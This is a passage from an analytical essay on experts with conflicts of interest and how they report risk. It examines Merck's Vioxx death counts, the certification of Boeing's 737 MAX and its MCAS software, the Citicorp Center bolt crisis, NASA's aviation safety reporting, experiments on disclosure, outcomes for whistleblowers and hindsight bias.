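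In July 2001, Merck sent a safety report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It gave 29 deaths with Vioxx and 17 with the placebo, and concluded that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk from the drug. The two counts compare as follows:

| Trial | April 2001, internal: Vioxx / placebo | July 2001, to the FDA: Vioxx / placebo | Deaths counted in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 13 / 3 | 14 / 8 | Up to three months after the trial ended |
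| Prevention | 21 / 9 | 15 / 9 | Up to 14 days after a patient stopped treatment |
| Both | 34 / 12 | 29 / 17 | |

The April analysis used an intention-to-treat count, which includes every death in the group to which the patient was randomly assigned, even if the patient had stopped taking the tablets. For the prevention trial, the July report used an on-treatment count, which includes only deaths that occur during treatment or shortly after the last dose. If a drug strains the heart, a patient might become breathless, stop taking the tablets and die three weeks later. An on-treatment count leaves that death out, although the drug may have caused it. In the prevention trial, the on-treatment count was six deaths lower than the intention-to-treat count in the Vioxx group and the same in the placebo group.

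In the treatment trial, the difference shrank because Merck counted deaths for longer. The extra months added one death to the Vioxx group and five to the placebo group, but these deaths came after the trial had ended and were less relevant to the drug's effects. Merck used different windows in different trials, but within each trial it used the same window for both groups. Some newspapers wrongly reported in 2008 that it had used a short window for patients on Vioxx and a long one for those on the placebo, which would have been cheating.

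Both counts total 46 deaths, which makes the effect of the choice of rule easy to see. The groups were almost the same size, so if Vioxx had no effect, each death was about equally likely to fall in either one. Merck's July split of 29 to 17 looked like it could easily be chance, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten. A split at least as uneven as its April figures, 34 to 12, would occur only about once in 600.

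On-treatment counts have legitimate uses. If a drug is dangerous only while people take it, deaths long afterwards can hide the effect, as Psaty and Kronmal acknowledge. Some of the later deaths in the prevention trial are also hard to blame on Vioxx. When Merck published that trial in 2005, it reported 12 deaths that occurred more than 48 weeks after patients had stopped treatment, 11 of them in the Vioxx group. Either the drug did lasting damage or part of that excess was chance. But Merck's plan for these trials specified an intention-to-treat analysis of safety, and the company's statistician had already done it, so Merck could have reported both counts and let the FDA judge.

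### The FDA's letter and the withdrawal

The figures Merck supplied still worried the FDA. On 5 December 2001, it asked whether the trials' oversight groups knew about the excess deaths, and whether they had commented on the ethics of continuing the prevention trial. The FDA assumed that the trial had a safety monitoring board, made up of outside experts who review the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping the trial.

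Merck replied that there was no such board. It had not given the figures to the ethics committees at the hospitals and clinics involved, because it did not believe it had found a safety problem. It described the deaths as "small numeric differences" that were "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Yet a month before the FDA's letter, Merck had circulated internal meeting slides that combined these two trials with a third. The slides showed about two and a half times as many deaths with Vioxx whichever way the deaths were counted, and neither result was easily explained by chance. The choice of counting rule therefore can't fully explain Merck's answer.

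The prevention trial continued for about two more years after the April memorandum. In 2002, Merck asked participants to consent again, this time to an extension. During the additional follow-up, another 20 people died in the Vioxx group and 12 in the placebo group. People taking Vioxx were also more likely to develop Alzheimer's, the disease the drug was meant to prevent in the trial. Psaty and Kronmal think a monitoring board would have stopped the trial early.

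Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat figures in 2003, without detailed analysis. The papers on the two trials, published in 2004 and 2005, listed deaths without statistical tests and described the drug as generally well tolerated. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a different placebo-controlled trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it. That trial ruled out the naproxen argument as a full explanation.

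### What Merck's analysts believed and who could have spoken

The April memorandum shows what a Merck statistician calculated, but not what senior researchers concluded from it. They might have thought the excess was a fluke, since the deaths had varied causes and a company that runs many trials will occasionally see an alarming result by chance. The FDA also struggled to interpret the deaths. One of its scientists, Lourdes Villalba, saw no single pattern in them except more fatal heart and circulatory problems, according to KFF Health News' *2002 Study Submitted to FDA Showed Possible Heart Risks Related To Vioxx*. Merck's researchers may therefore have been sincerely mistaken, perhaps helped by motivated reasoning. But that doesn't explain why the FDA had to wait until 2003 for the analysis that made chance look least likely.

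Merck's lawyer said in 2008 that the company had already rebutted the allegations in court. He and a spokesman also said that Merck had later sent the FDA revised figures. Psaty replied that Merck sent them in several heavily qualified reports that obscured the overall death rates, according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*.

Kronmal also had a stake. Lawyers for people suing Merck had paid him as an expert witness from 2005 to 2007, and he was still involved in cases when the paper appeared. Psaty had testified about Vioxx to the Senate but had not worked for either side in the lawsuits. Kronmal's stake matters most for his own analysis of the completed trials, which found 57 deaths with Vioxx and 29 with the placebo, a hazard ratio of 2.13. It matters less for the April figures because they come from Merck and the two researchers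 put the documents online for anyone to check.

Kronmal's result of 2.13 also allows a rough test of the insiders' accuracy. The April estimate of 2.99 was too high, though its interval included 2.13. The 29 and 17 deaths in the July report imply a ratio of about 1.7, which was at least as close. The July figures were misleading mainly because Merck presented them as showing no increased risk, even though the fuller count had made an increase hard to dismiss.

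Few people outside Merck could have corrected that impression. The researchers treating the patients did not know who was taking Vioxx and saw only their own part of the trial. The ethics committees had not received the figures, and there was no monitoring board. The FDA had enough data to raise the alarm, but a Stanford drug-safety specialist said in 2005 that no one had disclosed the Alzheimer's results before he found them on the agency's website. Merck's own staff could have corrected the impression only by going against their employer.

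Gardner was in a similar position at Saranac because his sponsors controlled what he could publish. Schepers had more freedom because he was there on behalf of the South African government. By his account, Brown asked him to withdraw his report on the cancers, and he refused because he had already posted it to Johannesburg. Brown then flew to South Africa to try to get it back.

Both sets of documents came out through lawsuits, which tend to expose cases where someone has been harmed and can sue. A lawyer for asbestos victims found Simpson's letters in 1977, more than 40 years after Simpson and Brown agreed to avoid publicity. Calhoun and Hiller point out that lawsuits can also encourage secrecy, because a manager who expects to be sued has a reason to withhold information that could help victims. In November 1933, a month before the meeting that endorsed confidentiality, Johns-Manville's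 directors authorised its president to settle claims from former employees on whatever terms he thought best for the company.

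## The Boeing 737 MAX: wrong assumptions and an inspector on the payroll

Merck and the asbestos manufacturers withheld evidence about products already in use, whereas Boeing had a warning about its 737 MAX airliner more than four years before the plane first carried passengers. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, details what Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), knew before the crashes. It draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

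### How one sensor could push the nose down

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. MCAS used a sensor near the nose to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle is too steep, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls. When the sensor showed a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

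Each plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had pulled it back up. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment had damaged such sensors on US planes.

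Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could turn it off by pulling back on the stick.

### The four-second assumption

Boeing let MCAS depend on one sensor because it did not rate a false activation as dangerous enough to need a backup. The FAA calls a failure catastrophic if it would probably kill several people, normally with the loss of the plane. Under its guidance, no single faulty part should be able to cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing gave a false activation the lower rating of "hazardous" because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already train for, and cut power to the stabiliser's motor within about four seconds. The FAA's guidance assumed the same reaction time.

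In 2012, two Boeing test pilots tried this in a simulator. One, with help from a crewmate, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the result catastrophic, because by then the pilot could no longer stop the plane from gaining too much speed. The engineer who reported the results asked colleagues whether to raise the rating to catastrophic, assuming that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough", but Boeing kept the lower rating.

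Two pilots are too few to show how common slow reactions are, but the design was safe only if nearly every crew reacted in time. If even 1% of crews took ten seconds, one false activation in 100 could destroy a plane. A slow reaction by one of the two, a professional test pilot, was therefore a good reason to run more tests. The simulator was also easier than a real emergency, because Boeing never tested the effect of all the other alarms a faulty sensor could set off. On the Lion Air flight, the faulty sensor also produced false speed and altitude readings and a false stall warning, so the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first.

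The FAA's four-second figure had little evidence behind it. An international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the MAX's certification after the crashes and found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times. An inspector with no ties to Boeing could have compared the design with that guidance and found nothing wrong. The simulator result could have exposed the error, but the House committee found no evidence that Boeing gave it to the FAA, airlines or pilots. Boeing repeated the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, the last a year after the MAX entered service. The company told the committee that no rule had required it to share those documents.

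### A stronger system and a shorter manual

MCAS could originally move the stabiliser at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that allowed MCAS to work at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a part failed.

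Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the managers who approved the redesign. He later told the committee's staff he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had found a false activation catastrophic. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers. Boeing had the data it needed to judge the risk, but the data had not reached one of the people making the decision.

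About three hours after the approval, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it, and a federal jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

Boeing had a large financial stake in how much training pilots would need. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 planes, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, emphasising a new function might have "a greater certification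 and training impact". The committee accepts that the description was technically accurate. The minutes show that cost influenced what Boeing chose to emphasise, but not that anyone at the meeting thought MCAS was dangerous.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA does not have enough specialists to check that every part of a new airliner meets its rules, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. The manufacturer continues to pay these authorised representatives. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had at first kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated both approvals to Boeing in the last few months before it certified the plane in March 2017.

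Delegation has an obvious advantage, since a company's own engineers usually know a design best. But the FAA benefits from their knowledge only if they pass it on. The House committee documented four cases in which they did not:

- A representative agreed in 2013 to the plan not to emphasise MCAS as a new function. The committee found no evidence that the FAA heard about this.
- At least four representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result.
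- One representative, who had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation after a test flight in 2016. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down if the readings were faulty, which was wrong.
- Another representative knew that Boeing was delivering planes on which the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work. The fault affected more than 80% of the fleet, and Boeing planned to leave it until 2020.

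Not all of this broke the FAA's rules, and the representative who asked about the sensors may have believed the colleague's answer. Fear may have discouraged some from speaking up. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing paid them and controlled their careers, so their checks were far from independent.

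The FAA's staff might have caught the problem if they had seen the whole design. Boeing gave them information about MCAS, but separate groups each received only fragments. The international panel thought the FAA would probably have examined the system more closely if its technical staff had known all the details.

### The FAA's projection of 15 more crashes

In December 2018, less than two months after the Lion Air crash, the FAA calculated the risk of leaving MCAS as it was. It projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. The FAA still allowed the MAX to keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix, and repeatedly said that it lacked the data to justify grounding the plane. The public learned of the projection only at a House hearing in December 2019.

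A rough calculation shows how officials could have found the short-term risk acceptable. Suppose the fleet would eventually average 4,000 planes over 40 years, or 160,000 plane-years of flying. Fifteen crashes would mean about one every 10,700 plane-years. If about 300 planes were flying during the roughly four months between the two crashes, they accumulated about 110 plane-years. The chance of another crash in that time would be about 1%.

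The second crash suggests that even the FAA's alarming projection may have been too low, although a single event with a 1% chance does not refute a forecast. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after that crash and later than China, the European Union and Canada. In December 2019, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the projection.

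Boeing and the FAA both appear to have believed the four-second assumption, so correcting it required better evidence rather than more candour. The slow pilot's result was such evidence, but it stayed with people who had no duty to disclose it and a financial reason not to draw attention to it. The FAA had a projection of 15 crashes and the power to ground the fleet, but no rule for deciding whether that projection required grounding. Because the figure was secret, airlines and pilots could not use it to decide for themselves whether to keep flying the plane.

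### Boeing's account and the Republicans' objections

Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA that MCAS would also operate at low speed, and that FAA staff had observed the stronger version in test flights. It also said that its engineers and pilots had considered whether a faulty sensor could activate MCAS again and again, and had concluded that crews could manage with familiar procedures. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, said the manual was meant to give pilots what they needed to fly the plane, not to teach them the details of its systems.

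The FAA's own draft review after the Lion Air crash partly supports Boeing, because it found gaps in what the company provided but no breach of the rules. The House committee's staff wrote that it was hard to know whether Boeing had been deceptive or shown poor judgment. The engineers' internal emails are consistent with sincere error, because those who dismissed the concerns told their own colleagues the problem was manageable. Muilenburg's explanation is harder to reconcile with the 2013 minutes, which mention certification and training but not clarity for pilots.

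In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), Boeing admitted responsibility for those acts in an agreement that postponed prosecution. The agreement also let Boeing avoid a trial, so the admission is weak evidence of what the two employees believed.

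Sam Graves, the House committee's senior Republican, called the investigation partisan and said that Congress should base its reforms on experts' recommendations. An expert review commissioned by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should improve delegation rather than abandon it. Although the Democrats chose which documents to highlight and how to describe them, the simulator result, the minutes and the engineers' questions all come from Boeing's own records, and the international panel independently criticised the FAA's assumptions about pilots.

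### New certification rules and the court cases

Congress changed the law in December 2020 with support from both parties. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The FAA must check assumptions about pilots' behavior before it delegates approval of critical design features. It must also approve the manufacturer's employees who will act on its behalf. These rules would have required Boeing to disclose how MCAS could fail, and the FAA to examine the four-second assumption. However, the employees who act for the FAA still depend on the manufacturer for their pay.

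The criminal case ended without a trial. In May 2024, the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. A year later, the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 but criticised the new agreement (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case*). The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused in May to reconsider (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer objects that the same court had called their challenge to the first agreement premature in 2023 and then ruled that it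 came too late.

Civil cases against Boeing continue. In August 2026, a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations employee who died in the Ethiopian crash (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*, 2026). Boeing accepted full responsibility for that crash in open court, with his widow present (Finn, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). In July, an appeals court overturned a ruling that had let investors sue as a group over claims that Boeing concealed the MAX's safety problems (Law360, *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*).

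## Professional norms, disclosure and the protection of dissent

The engineers who certified the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf owed a duty to the public, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. An employer can't cancel a professional norm, but whether the norm can outweigh experts' stake in the answer depends largely on the consequences they face for breaking or following it.

### How a norm can offset a stake

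Suppose a manager asks an engineer to sign a report that understates a danger. An engineer who refuses will lose the job, and about $150,000 in pay while looking for another. But an engineer who needs a licence to practise could lose it by signing, along with $2 million in future earnings. If there is a 10% chance that the licensing board would discover the false report, the expected cost of signing is $200,000, so an engineer who cared only about money would refuse. If the chance were 5%, the expected cost would fall to $100,000 and the same engineer would sign.

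The licence has this effect only because the employer can't revoke it. Personal liability for damages works similarly, unless an employer or insurer pays them. A written standard for methods gives an expert something to cite when a manager wants a different answer, and it helps others, especially colleagues who know the method, see when the expert has departed from it. But a norm against false reports does little to prevent sincere mistakes, and a standard can be wrong, as the FAA's assumption about pilots' reaction times probably was.

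### Actuaries' signatures and engineers' duty to the public

Most American property and liability insurers must appoint a qualified actuary to sign a yearly opinion on whether their reserves are reasonable. An insurer that dislikes the opinion can replace the actuary, but NAIC's *2024 Regulatory Guidance Document* (2024), from the association of state insurance regulators, requires it to notify its home state's regulator within five business days. Within another ten business days, the insurer must also report any disagreements it had with the actuary about the opinion during the previous 24 months, according to the State of Connecticut. The departing actuary writes a separate letter, which the insurer must pass on, so the regulator can compare the two accounts.

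A rule published by the Illinois General Assembly also bars actuaries from signing if, in the past five years, they resigned or lost a post for failing to follow accepted actuarial standards. These rules make it harder to punish an honest actuary, but the insurer still chooses and pays the person who signs. A signature also does not guarantee that the reserves will be adequate.

American states license engineers, and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) argues that this licence creates a duty to the state's citizens. The society's code requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

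The society's ethics board interprets this duty strictly. In one of its cases, a city engineer found that a sewage plant was too small for the waste it would receive. Her superior ordered her to discuss the problem only with him and threatened her job. She told other city officials anyway, and he relieved her of responsibility for the sewage system. The board concluded that she still had to report the danger to the proper authorities.

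The code gives such an engineer little protection. In another case, NSPE acknowledged that whistleblowers may have to "pay the price of loss of employment". Elden, in *Should Exempted Engineers in Industry Be Expected to Protect the Public*, objects that the public expects engineers to protect it even though their employers can dismiss them at will. Many engineers in industry are also exempt from licensing, so they don't risk losing a licence if they keep quiet.

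### The bolts in Citicorp Center

Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan, opened in 1977. It stands on four tall columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners, which left room for a church underneath. William LeMessurier, its structural engineer, gave the steel frame large diagonal braces to resist the wind. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) made public what happened after the tower opened.

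In June 1978, a student's question about the columns led LeMessurier to calculate the effect of winds that hit the building's corners. He found that they increased the force in some braces by 40%. He had recently learned that his New York office had let the steel contractor bolt the braces' joints instead of welding them. In July, he discovered that the office had designed the bolts only for winds that hit the building's faces.

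The bolts were especially sensitive to the error because wind pulls the joints apart while the building's weight presses them together, and the bolts carry only the difference. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. A 40% stronger pull raises the force on the bolts to 140 − 75 = 65, an increase of 160%, which is the figure LeMessurier calculated. His office had also left out a safety factor because of how it had classified the braces.

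Canadian wind-tunnel specialists then told him that the forces could be even higher. He calculated that a storm strong enough to break the weakest joint, and so bring down the tower, would occur about once in 16 years. If he was right, the chance of at least one such storm in the next decade was 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48%. A 410-ton concrete block near the top, which reduced the building's sway, would lower the risk to once in 55 years, but it needed electricity, which a storm could cut off.

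LeMessurier expected lawsuits, probable bankruptcy and disgrace if he told anyone. He considered staying silent, because he believed the only other person who fully understood the problem would not reveal it. Instead, he told his insurers and the architect, and within days they had told Citicorp. Welders worked at night to attach steel plates over more than 200 joints. They had strengthened the most critical joints by 1 September, when Hurricane Ella approached New York and then turned out to sea, and they finished the work in October.

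Disclosing the flaw in the Citicorp tower harmed William LeMessurier less than he had feared. Citicorp accepted $2 million, the amount his insurer had agreed to pay, and his reputation improved. Staying silent was also risky for him, because a collapse would have ruined him. Still, he acted before anyone forced him to. Leslie Robertson, an engineer who advised on the repairs, admired his openness and doubted that every engineer would have done the same.

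Much of this account comes from LeMessurier himself, and former colleagues dispute parts of it. Kremer's *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case* quotes Robert McNamara, who managed the project in LeMessurier's main office. McNamara says that LeMessurier had considered corner winds during the original design and dismissed them, and had discussed the change to bolts before it went ahead. If McNamara is right, LeMessurier was more responsible for the errors than he admitted.

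### Whether the tower was in danger

Engineers have since questioned whether the repairs were necessary. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section and Mid-Side*, Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) analysed a similar tower using measurements from 500 pressure sensors on a wind-tunnel model. Corner winds put 20 to 30% less demand on the braces and supporting columns than face winds did. *Blown Away*, an article from NIST, the US standards agency where the researchers worked, concluded that a tower safe in face winds would also be safe in corner winds, whether its builders had used bolts or welds.

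Duthinh later examined results from the original wind-tunnel tests and suggested that LeMessurier had mistakenly treated a corner wind as two face winds, each at full strength at the same moment. This doubled the calculated force in some braces, but the peaks don't coincide. Computers in 1978 could not calculate the force in every brace from moment to moment, so he had to simplify.

These studies do not show that the actual bolts were strong enough. Park and colleagues lacked complete blueprints and chose the sizes of the steel members themselves. They also used wind data for a building on open ground, without Manhattan's other towers around it. NIST's conclusion assumes that the tower was safe in face winds, which is uncertain if the office left out a necessary safety factor. Kremer also reports a letter from Robertson's office implying that the problems were worse than LeMessurier had acknowledged.

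LeMessurier may therefore have overstated the danger, even though he had strong reasons to want a lower figure. His willingness to accept the consequences is good evidence that he believed his estimate but weaker evidence that it was right. Engineers Ireland published criticism that he released neither his internal report nor the wind-tunnel results, which would have let others check his estimate.

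### What Citicorp and its engineers told the public

On 8 August 1978, Citicorp announced that it was strengthening the tower and that engineers had assured it there was "no danger". LeMessurier had supplied the cover story, which cited new data showing that winds might be slightly stronger than expected. The city's acting building commissioner repeated it. Kremer reports that LeMessurier also told a trade magazine that the building had well over the support it needed. A newspaper strike then stopped most reporters in the city from asking more questions, and the public did not learn the truth until 1995.

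Officials prepared to evacuate the tower and the surrounding blocks without telling the people who lived and worked there. LeMessurier later defended what he called "white lies" as a way to avoid spreading terror. He had some grounds, because the tower seemed safe in ordinary weather and forecasters could usually give warning of a hurricane. But Robertson worried about a sudden tornado, which would leave little time to evacuate.

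In *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy*, a case closely modelled on Citicorp, NSPE's ethics board called the engineer's prompt report to the client "commendable" but judged the secrecy unethical. Thousands of people had depended for months on an untested evacuation plan. The board thought both the structural engineer and the city's engineer should have pressed for the public to be told.

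Secrecy also kept other engineers from learning from the mistake. In April 1995, LeMessurier gave a conference paper on wind engineering that discussed Citicorp Center at length without mentioning the crisis. According to Kremer, LeMessurier also told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that another fifty-storey building was likely to collapse, but refused to identify it. Professional duty may have led him to report the danger at Citicorp Center to people who could fix it, but his public statements still did not match his private beliefs.

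### Reporting aviation hazards to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System changes what people have at stake when they report mistakes by protecting them. *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, traces the system to a 1974 airline crash that revealed how little safety information people in aviation were sharing. The FAA created the programme in 1975 but soon had NASA handle the reports, because people would speak more freely to an agency that does not punish them. Anyone can report a hazard, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

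FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the protections. NASA removes details that could identify anyone and returns the part of the form that names the reporter, without keeping a copy. The FAA can't use the report to punish a violation. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives any fine or licence suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was not deliberate.
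- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

NASA passes reports about accidents or crimes to the authorities with names attached, but someone who broke a rule through an ordinary mistake usually gains by reporting it.

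NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It has collected over 2.3 million in total and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. The alerts are good evidence that the system identifies possible hazards, but they do not show how many were fixed or how many accidents the fixes prevented. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how common a hazard is, because pilots often file to obtain the waiver.

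Reporting hazards is not enough if regulators don't act on the reports. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. According to *Flying*, helicopters and commercial planes had more than 15,000 close encounters at the nearby airport between October 2021 and December 2024, 85 of them extremely close. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the Federal Aviation Administration had neither analysed the safety data sufficiently nor acted in time.

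NASA's system was one of several that collected data on close encounters, and NTSB (2026) noted that estimates of their number conflicted. The larger problem, according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, was that the FAA mostly reviewed events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, so it missed the pattern. The investigators also heard that FAA staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad.

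### When disclosure makes advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. The idea is that people will discount advice if they know what the adviser stands to gain. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking people to estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, while their advisers could examine it closely.

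Advisers who earned more when the estimators were accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if the estimators did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, so their average estimate rose from about $17 without disclosure to $18 with it.

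Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount the advice, and because the warning made them feel entitled to be biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both explanations in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and again found that disclosure could backfire. Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, using a market where advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the bias worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

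Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, and feedback, sanctions and norms may reduce its harmful effects. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Real advisers may be sincerely biased, which is harder to spot. Cain helped to run the original study, so he has some stake in defending it, but the objection is reasonable. Estimating the value of coins for small payments also differs greatly from judging risk professionally, so the coin experiments show that disclosure can backfire but don't show that it usually does.

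### What happens to employees who report fraud

Employees often have information that outsiders lack. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. A 2007 version of the paper found that employees exposed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16% and the media 14%. These percentages cover only frauds that came to light, so they do not show how often employees detect fraud or how many know about one and say nothing.

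In 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person alleged being fired, forced to quit or given significantly different duties, according to a passage from the study quoted by Fulcrum Inquiry (2007). Whistleblowers who stayed anonymous may have fared better, and some of those named might have lost their jobs anyway, because exposing a fraud can bring down a company. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a larger study, found substantial financial costs for ordinary employees but not for middle and senior managers.

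Financial rewards can partly compensate whistleblowers. According to the same study, they can expect an average of about $140,000 under the False Claims Act, a US law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards encouraged detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. The threat of exposure also seems to deter some fraud. Research by the accounting scholar Lee, described by Chicago Booth, found that state versions of the law reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%.

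Professional norms can work without outside enforcement, but the evidence suggests they do so unreliably. Gujarat's pollution auditors always had a duty to report accurately, but their reports were accurate far more often once plants no longer chose and paid them and someone else rechecked their readings. Employees outside licensed professions, including most of those who have warned about risks at AI companies, have even less protection because no licensing board can back them against an employer.

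## What disasters studied afterwards can and cannot show

Outsiders read the asbestos executives' letters, Merck's death counts and Boeing's simulator result only after people had died. Knowing the outcome changes how people read such documents, and disasters are an unrepresentative sample of risky decisions. Both problems make it harder to learn from past cases why some experts with a stake in the answer judged risks accurately.

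### Hindsight bias and the old memo

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave students in Israel a 150-word account of a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The account included reasons to expect either side to do well. The Gurkhas were few but fought bravely on their own ground, and the British officers became cautious only after defeats. The students then estimated the probability of a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

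Fischhoff randomly divided 100 students into five groups of 20. He told one group nothing about how the war ended and told each of the others that a different one of the four outcomes had happened, so three groups received false information. Students told nothing gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. He repeated the test with other students and other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability after hearing that it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

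Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won rated the officers' new caution as much more relevant than students who had heard no outcome did. When Fischhoff asked students who had been told the outcome to answer as if they did not know it, this hardly helped, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. They made nearly the same error when guessing what uninformed students would answer.

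Suppose a scientist wrote to a manager that the extra deaths in a drug trial were worrying but could be due to chance. A reader who knows the drug killed people will notice "worrying" and may read "could be due to chance" as an excuse. If the drug proved safe, the same reader would probably think the scientist was careful. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who wrote that before a disaster a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

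In his experiment, learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If the evidence in the memo supported a 25% chance that the drug was harmful, or odds of 1 to 3, doubling the odds would give 2 to 3, or 40%. The scientist would then seem to have known considerably more than the evidence showed.

The size of the bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, from a group that tracks repeat experiments, lists one successful replication of the study and two failed ones. The successful one, with 890 participants, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect among 431 Brazilians on its main test, and an effect of only 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. Some revision is also reasonable, because an outcome can teach people about its causes. If a drug turns out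 to be deadly, the early deaths were probably not due to chance. The mistake is to assume the scientist could have been equally sure at the time.

### Outcome bias and the manager's decision

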